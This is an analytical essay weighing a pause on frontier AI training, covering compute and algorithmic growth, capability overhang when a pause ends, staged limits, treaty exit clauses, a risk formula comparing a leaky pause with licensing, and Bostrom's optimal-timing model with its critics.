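Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the total computing power of all AI chips will grow about as fast, or nearly 16 times in three years. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown faster still, at 5 times a year since 2020. Most of that growth came from higher spending, since training costs rose 3.5 times a year while chip performance per dollar rose only about 49 percent a year. If a company spent as much on its first training run after a three-year pause as on its last one before the pause, it would get only about 3.3 times the computing power.

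Progress in methods is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts it at about threefold a year, counting both new techniques and better data. In 2025, Amodei guessed fourfold. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that both figures overstate the progress in training methods. It estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer (the design behind today's language models), total less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year.

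One of the post's objections is that some estimates count the same progress twice. When a company buys more chips, its engineers must work hard to keep them all running efficiently. Counting that work as an improvement in methods, and then multiplying by the number of chips, exaggerates the total. This is a fair warning about the calculation above. But the 30 percent figure is too low for predicting a jump because it leaves out better data and new kinds of training. The post's author also admits having no experience training language models.

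Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. They caution that better data might matter less for large models.

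Some training methods barely help small models but help large ones a lot. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves almost nothing in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Under a cap on computing power, researchers might not notice such a method, or might have no way to test it. Its benefits would then arrive with the extra computing power when the cap was lifted.

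The possible jump after three years varies enormously with these inputs:

| Yearly growth in computing power for one run | Methods improve 1.3 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 times (same budget, better chips) | 7 | 89 | 3,300 |
| 2.5 times (in line with chip sales) | 34 | 422 | 16,000 |
| 5 times (recent trend for frontier models) | 275 | 3,400 | 125,000 |

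The highest figure is implausible because training runs cannot grow twice as fast as the supply of chips for long, and the tenfold gain is only a rumor. Still, the figure in the middle of the table is about twice the example's 216, so the example doesn't obviously exaggerate the potential.

### Catching up or resuming

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if someone evades or suddenly ends the limit and developers can then catch up with where they would have been without it. If they instead resume at the old rate, a three-year pause delays everything by three years. He expects the outcome to be somewhere between full catch-up and none.

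Capability may not catch up fully when a pause ends, partly because developers learn from each training run how to do a bigger one. Stein-Perlman asks whether a company could go straight to a run of 10^28 operations without wasting much of the computing power. If spending far more than anyone has before adds little capability, developers will have to scale up in steps even if the law allows a larger jump.

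Companies may also lack the money or data centers for a jump in capability when a pause ends. AI progress brings in revenue, investment, skilled staff and useful data, which help produce more progress, and a pause would weaken this cycle. Spending has driven most of the growth in training runs, so a fall in investment could shrink the jump considerably. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so companies that stopped building could not catch up immediately.

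Companies could keep selling their existing models during most proposed pauses and use the revenue to buy chips. Some data center construction is also far along. Epoch AI expects one Meta site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest known site today. Investors who expected a pause to end on a known date would have good reason to keep funding construction.

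A pause might also push researchers toward better methods. Stein-Perlman doubts this because he sees no reason companies wouldn't already be improving their methods as fast as they can. But Lorica (2026) reports Anthropic's warning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. The warning is more convincing now that AI does part of the research, because companies could use the computing power freed by a cap to run more AI researchers.

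How much a country loses by pausing alone also depends on whether its companies can catch up to where they would have been without the pause. If they can do so quickly, capability would jump, but they may regain much of the lead they gave up. If they can only resume at the old rate, there would be no jump, and they would not make up the lost time. Critics who predict both a lost lead and a huge jump need to explain why the companies would make up the lost progress but not catch up with their rivals.

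OpenAI may have accidentally tested whether capability jumps when a pause ends. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. For much of the earlier period, it was nearly flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

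In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) attributes the acceleration to an overhang. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued and its computing power grew. When it solved the problem, it applied the accumulated research and extra computing power within about half a year.

If that is right, developers can release an overhang in months. Nine months at the new rate would improve the score as much as five years at the old one. But the old rate includes the stall, so the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI returned to its earlier path or moved ahead of it. AI's growing help with research may also explain some of the acceleration. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve partly reflects how OpenAI measured the score.

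The stall was also very different from a legal pause because competitors kept working, and OpenAI could learn from them. OpenAI's models also kept improving through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The episode is decent evidence that a company can catch up in one part of training, but weak evidence about what would happen after a whole industry stopped.

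### Why a jump is worse than steady progress

At the example's growth rates, effective compute normally increases sixfold each year. Over three years of steady progress, researchers could find a flaw in the first year's models, try a fix on the second year's and see whether it still worked on the third's. If effective compute instead jumped 216-fold at once, researchers would see all the new behavior for the first time in a single generation of models, and those models might already be dangerous.

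Researchers also learn the most when they are close to dangerous capabilities, because they have better models to study and a clearer idea of what the danger looks like. Stein-Perlman therefore thinks time is most valuable near that point, and a jump would take that time away. Belrose's case against a pause relied on a similar fear of sudden jumps. Steady progress also lets governments and auditors practice on systems that are not yet catastrophic.

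A jump might also make existing safety tests useless before anyone had replaced them. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as pretraining improves. A company that trained a dangerous model on a large stock of stored chips could also use those chips to run a great many copies immediately, since running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model.

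Safety research also accumulates during a pause. Researchers could spend three years learning why existing models misbehave and building better tools to monitor them, then apply what they learned to the next model. This would make a jump less dangerous to the extent that the lessons carry over to much stronger systems. Nobody can be sure they will until such systems exist, so it would be unwise to rely on the research to make a sudden jump safe.

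### Raising the limit in stages

A government can avoid a sudden jump in capability by relaxing a limit gradually. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and later resume in a worse position, but sees choosing the pace of development as different.

A gradual exit has to last a long time, though. After the three-year pause in the example, developers could use 216 times as much effective compute as the law had allowed, and that potential would still be growing sixfold a year. If the government let actual models improve sixfold a year as well, the gap would never close. If it let them improve sixfold every six months, closing the gap would take another three years, with AI progressing at twice its normal speed. A government can therefore promise this kind of exit from a three-year pause only if it can enforce a limit for six years in total.

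Pachocki has proposed limits that rise when safety research reaches agreed milestones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how companies would promise not to cross each limit on pretraining loss until they were better able to understand and monitor AI behavior. Such a limit restrains better methods as well as bigger training runs, so it holds back more progress than a compute cap does. For the same reason, capability would jump more if the limit were suddenly abolished.

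A limit on pretraining loss would also not cover reinforcement learning, so companies would have an incentive to push that stage harder. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. They consider the limit worthwhile, but less so than other ways of slowing AI down.

Another approach slows the growth of the overhang. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. They estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Methods should improve more slowly under the cap. But the chips would still exist, the extra customers would help pay for more of them,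 and a company could switch them back to capabilities research as soon as the rule ended. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to adopt something more durable.

### How agreements end

Past treaties give little reason to expect an orderly exit from a pause. Finke reviewed agreements on weapons, emissions and the ozone layer, and found that none of them specified what would have to be achieved before the whole treaty could end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year. The United States and Russia renewed New START, which limited their nuclear weapons, a month before it would have lapsed. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired, and neither this nor the two withdrawals happened because the danger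 had passed.

Ending a pause on a fixed date is simple, and governments have often set end dates in other treaties. But Finke notes that developers who were confident the pause would not be renewed could prepare for its end, so governments might need extra rules against such preparation. Ending the pause when safety research has made enough progress would tie its length more closely to the danger, but countries would find it harder to agree on whether the condition had been met.

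He recommends combining the two. An agreement to limit training compute would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A country could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

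Giving people time to work out the conditions is sensible, since nobody can state them precisely now. But if the members still can't agree on what is safe, letting the agreement end would lift the whole cap at once. After five years of computing power doubling annually, developers could immediately train with 32 times as much as the cap allowed. A slow, scheduled increase would be a safer default, although some countries might refuse to join on those terms.

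The four months' notice has a similar problem. Finke based it on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, to give members time to respond if an outsider started building one. But a member that already had a large stock of chips would not need to build anything. It could start training the day its notice expired and, if the run took three or four months, have a much stronger model within eight months of announcing its departure.

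### How much of the delay survives

The effect of overhang depends on how far developers catch up and on how close dangerous AI was when the pause began. The table shows a three-year pause that starts now, with steady progress before and after any jump. Developers who catch up halfway gain a year and a half of progress as soon as the pause ends. The last column gives the time developers spend on the final stage before dangerous AI, which takes a year at the normal pace.

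| Danger without a pause | After the pause, developers | Danger with the pause | Delay | Time spent on the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 4 years | Resume at the old rate | In 7 years | 3 years | 12 months |
| In 4 years | Catch up halfway | In 5.5 years | 1.5 years | 12 months |
| In 4 years | Catch up fully | In 4 years | None | 12 months |
| In 2 years | Resume at the old rate | In 5 years | 3 years | 12 months |
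| In 2 years | Catch up halfway | In 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| In 2 years | Catch up fully | In 3 years | 1 year | None |

Overhang cancels the delay only if developers catch up fully and the danger would have arrived after the pause ended anyway. Full catch-up seems unlikely, because it requires investment to continue as if there were no pause and developers to skip several sizes of training run without trouble. Resuming at exactly the old rate also seems unlikely if chips and methods keep improving, and OpenAI's recent progress is evidence against it. Overhang therefore probably shortens the delay without eliminating it. Someone who expects a three-year pause to postpone the danger by three years overvalues the pause unless it also restricts chips and research, or ends very gradually.

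The last two rows are more worrying than they appear from the delay alone. A pause that begins when dangerous AI is two years away still postpones it, but developers pass through some or all of the final stage in a single jump. In the last row, they get three years of work on today's models instead of two years on steadily stronger ones. That could be worse if most of what they need to learn shows up only in the stronger models. A secret program that used the stored chips and methods before the pause ended would be worse still, because it would also cut the three years short.

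## When a leaky pause still beats smaller measures

A pause that some developers evade, and that ends with a jump in capability, can still leave less risk than the alternatives. Whether it does depends on four numbers:

- *r*, the risk of catastrophe without a pause
- *h*, the risk if the pause holds, including any danger after it ends
- *f*, the risk if the pause fails, which could be higher than *r* if work has moved to less careful developers
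- *a*, the chance that the pause holds

On average, the pause leaves a risk of *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*. It therefore lowers the risk by

*r* − [*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*]

Someone who values the pause as if it eliminated risk credits it with all of *r*. In effect, she assumes that the pause will certainly hold and that no danger remains when it does.

### Two illustrative cases

In the first of these invented cases, AI is fairly dangerous and a smaller measure, such as strict licensing, works fairly well. In the second, AI is extremely dangerous and the smaller measure does little.

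| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a pause (*r*) | 20% | 90% |
| Risk if the pause holds (*h*) | 5% | 30% |
| Risk if the pause fails (*f*) | 25% | 95% |
| Chance that the pause holds (*a*) | 50% | 50% |
| Average risk with the pause | 15% | 62.5% |
| Points of risk the pause removes | 5 | 27.5 |
| Points the smaller measure removes | 6 | 9 |

In the first case, a supporter who holds the as-if-zero view credits the pause with removing 20 points of risk, but it removes only 5. The smaller measure is slightly better, so she chooses the wrong policy. In the second case, she overrates the pause by 62.5 points, a much bigger error, but still chooses correctly because the pause removes three times as much risk as the alternative.

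The pause is exactly as good as a measure that removes *s* points when its chance of holding is

*a* = (*s* + *f* − *r*) / (*f* − *h*)

This break-even chance is (6 + 25 − 20) / (25 − 5), or 55 percent, in the first case and (9 + 95 − 90) / (95 − 30), or about 22 percent, in the second. A pause is worse than doing nothing if its chance of holding is below 25 percent in the first case or about 8 percent in the second, as calculated by setting *s* to zero.

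The cases differ in how dangerous AI is and in how well the smaller measure works. Varying the two separately shows which matters more. The measure removes 30 percent of the risk in the first case and only 10 percent in the second. The middle row uses the estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving 2026) of a roughly 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. It assumes that a pause would leave a 15 percent risk if it held and a 55 percent risk if it failed.

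| Risk without a pause | Break-even chance against a measure that removes a tenth of the risk | Against one that removes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 55% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 22% | 49% |

With these numbers, a pause needs about a 50% chance of holding to match the stronger measure, however dangerous AI is, and a much lower chance to match the weaker one. So someone who expects licensing to achieve little can reasonably accept a pause that will probably break down, even if she thinks the danger is fairly low.

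When a pause and a smaller measure are close in value, the harm done by a failed pause can decide which is better. If failure left the risk at 20 percent in the first case, instead of raising it to 25, the pause would remove 7.5 points and beat the smaller measure. But nobody can currently estimate the effects of displacement and overhang to within 5 points. A pause can also collapse early or late, so *f* has to be an average over both kinds of failure.

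### Adoption, enforcement and combinations

The comparison assumes that governments have already adopted the pause. Suppose instead that a campaign in the second case had a 10 percent chance of winning the pause, or a 50 percent chance of winning the smaller measure. Campaigning for the pause would remove 2.75 points on average, and campaigning for the measure would remove 4.5. The pause would be the better goal only if its chance of adoption were above about 16 percent.

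Enforcement can also create new risks, such as a war over a suspected secret project. If enforcement added 2 percentage points of risk whether or not the pause held, the break-even chance would rise from 55 to 65 percent in the first case, but only from 22 to 25 percent in the second.

Governments can also adopt both measures. If licensing removed 30 percent of the risk remaining under the pause in the first case, the two together would leave a risk of 10.5 percent. That is a reduction of 9.5 points, compared with 5 for the pause alone and 6 for licensing alone. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists restraint as one of three things that make AI development safer, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge how much risk a new system poses. A pause that gives researchers time but no funding or access to models would reduce risk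 by much less than it could.

A fallback plan like Lifland's, for use if talks with China fail, lowers *f* because a slow, planned restart should leave less risk than an unplanned race.

### The cost of waiting

Even if a pause works perfectly, people who might have benefited from advanced AI will die during it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to measure this loss. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most diseases and reverse aging.

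He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, and so live about 1,400 more years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that limit would fall to 33 percent.

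The more useful version of the model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, for example, a 20 percent risk falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. Bostrom's results include these waiting times:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
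| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The model's optimal delay before launch, in years, is ln[*p*(*m* + *k*) / (*m* − *n*)] / *k*, where *p* is the initial risk and *m* and *n* are the yearly death rates before launch (1/40) and after it (1/1,400). If research cuts the risk by a share *g* each year, the rate of safety progress, *k*, is −ln(1 − *g*). A negative result means launching immediately. With an initial risk of 20 percent and a 10 percent yearly cut, the model launches when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year of research would then lower the risk by slightly less than 2 percentage points, which is too little to make up for the deaths during that year.

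Long waits are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, and waiting achieves little if research is extremely slow. Further assumptions change the numbers but rarely the pattern. Valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before lengthens the 8-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. Bostrom then adds the possibility that people value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries, which raises the best wait to 1.1 years.

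He also expects safety research to speed up once developers have the actual system to study. In one scenario, that system is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for another year, before slowing again. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause between building the system and deploying it is about nine months. At 50 percent, it is 1.3 years. If the decision-maker could also speed up development, the best plan in the model would be to skip all five years and still pause for 1.3 years at the end.

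Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like the surgical pause Alexander described, this approach depends on someone stopping at the right moment. The model also assumes that everyone else stops, which means setting *a* at 1. Hurrying toward a dangerous system in order to pause there would be a terrible plan if the pause failed. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has such control over timing, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

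His death rate can also be used to estimate how much delay matters in the two illustrative cases. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone, and a pause would delay superintelligence by five years if it held and not at all if it failed. About 12 percent of people alive today would die during a five-year delay. In the first case, an average person's chance of living to see a safe superintelligence would be 79 percent with the pause and 80 percent without it, so the delay would cancel the benefit. In the second case, the pause would raise that chance from 10 percent to 33 percent. A few years' delay is a serious objection to a pause that barely lowers the risk, but a weak one when extinction is otherwise probable.

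### Whose lives count

These results count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people also care about future generations, and that few would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

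Commenters on LessWrong raised similar objections to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long lives for themselves. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, said that extinction and the peaceful death of everyone now alive would count as equally bad in such an analysis if people lived equally long in both. Bostrom replied that he considers this narrow view one part of a reasonable view, not a complete account of what matters. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might exist centuries from now. They do, but a government can spend little on future people and still care whether any will exist.

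Another commenter tested how much this assumption matters by rebuilding the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent, and that risk falling by 10 percent a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 6 percent, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 more years. The commenter also found that one of Bostrom's waiting times for an initial risk of 95 percent should be about 31 years instead of 14.3, but this error does not affect the general pattern.

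Even people who count future generations can have reason to accept some AI risk, because other dangers continue while they wait. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese argues that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if AI is more dangerous than all other threats, such as engineered diseases, combined, and tends to raise it if AI is less dangerous. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish decision-makers would accept a higher risk.

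Delay would do less harm if people could live longer without superintelligence. When Bostrom assumes that death rates fall sharply before launch, the best pause becomes longer, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. He told commenters that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on aging, which he considers another reason to pause late. That would also be a reason to let medical AI continue during a pause.

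### Fourteen ways a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. Several overlap with the failures on PauseAI's own list. They affect different parts of the comparison:

| What changes | Some of Bostrom's concerns |
|---|---|
| The pause is less likely to hold | Countries cheat, or work moves elsewhere |
| More risk if it fails | Less scrupulous developers take over, or a national security exemption moves work into the military |
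| More risk even if it holds | Capability jumps afterward, or the world stays exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced |
| Costs outside the formula | Recession, a totalitarian enforcement system, or a pause that never ends |
| Harm from the campaign itself | Ignored warnings lose credibility, supporters become extremists, or the industry closes ranks against safety researchers |

Like PauseAI, Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list. Some of the 14 items exclude each other, so adding them all up would overstate the case against a pause. For example, a pause that never ends can't be followed by a sudden jump in capability. Several items, such as empty paperwork and work moving abroad, could also result from licensing.

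A commenter on LessWrong called most of the list "strawmen", arguing that many of the items describe an unsuccessful pause. A successful one, in the commenter's view, would also stop progress in chips and training methods and last until there was a consensus on safety or on accepting the risk. The commenter also argued that stopping too early was a reasonable worry in 2023 but not in 2026, that the economy prospered before advanced AI, and that controls on nuclear materials have not produced a world dictatorship.

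The point about nuclear materials is good, though AI research might be harder to police as computing gets cheaper. But like PauseAI, the commenter answers the possibility of failure partly by defining a pause as one that succeeds, which leaves *f* out of the comparison. The commenter is more convincing in arguing that a pause can fail without making things worse than racing ahead. If *f* is no higher than *r*, even a small chance of success lowers the risk, although another measure might lower it more.

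A pause that lasts until there is agreement on safety also makes Bostrom's 2023 worry about a permanent ban more plausible. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, similarly fears that even a temporary pause would probably end the investment boom behind recent progress, and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a 2023 reply to Bostrom, put the chance of a permanent halt between 1 and 10 percent, assuming that advanced AI is not too hard to build and civilization survives the next few decades. It quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who thought the risk of stopping for too long was real but far smaller than the risk of not stopping for long enough.

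How likely these failures are depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom is most favorable to a leading company using its own lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads are short today, so such a pause would be too. A government moratorium could last longer, and he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent if it came from a popular movement against AI than from a practical decision by officials. An international ban with no exemptions could prevent a military race, but it would stop development everywhere if strictly enforced and leave it to the least cooperative states if not.

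He sees more promise in a limited agreement if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems are close to being built. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest data centers were idle. This pause would be easier to verify than a ban on research and less likely to become permanent, but it would give researchers only a short time to make the next systems safe.
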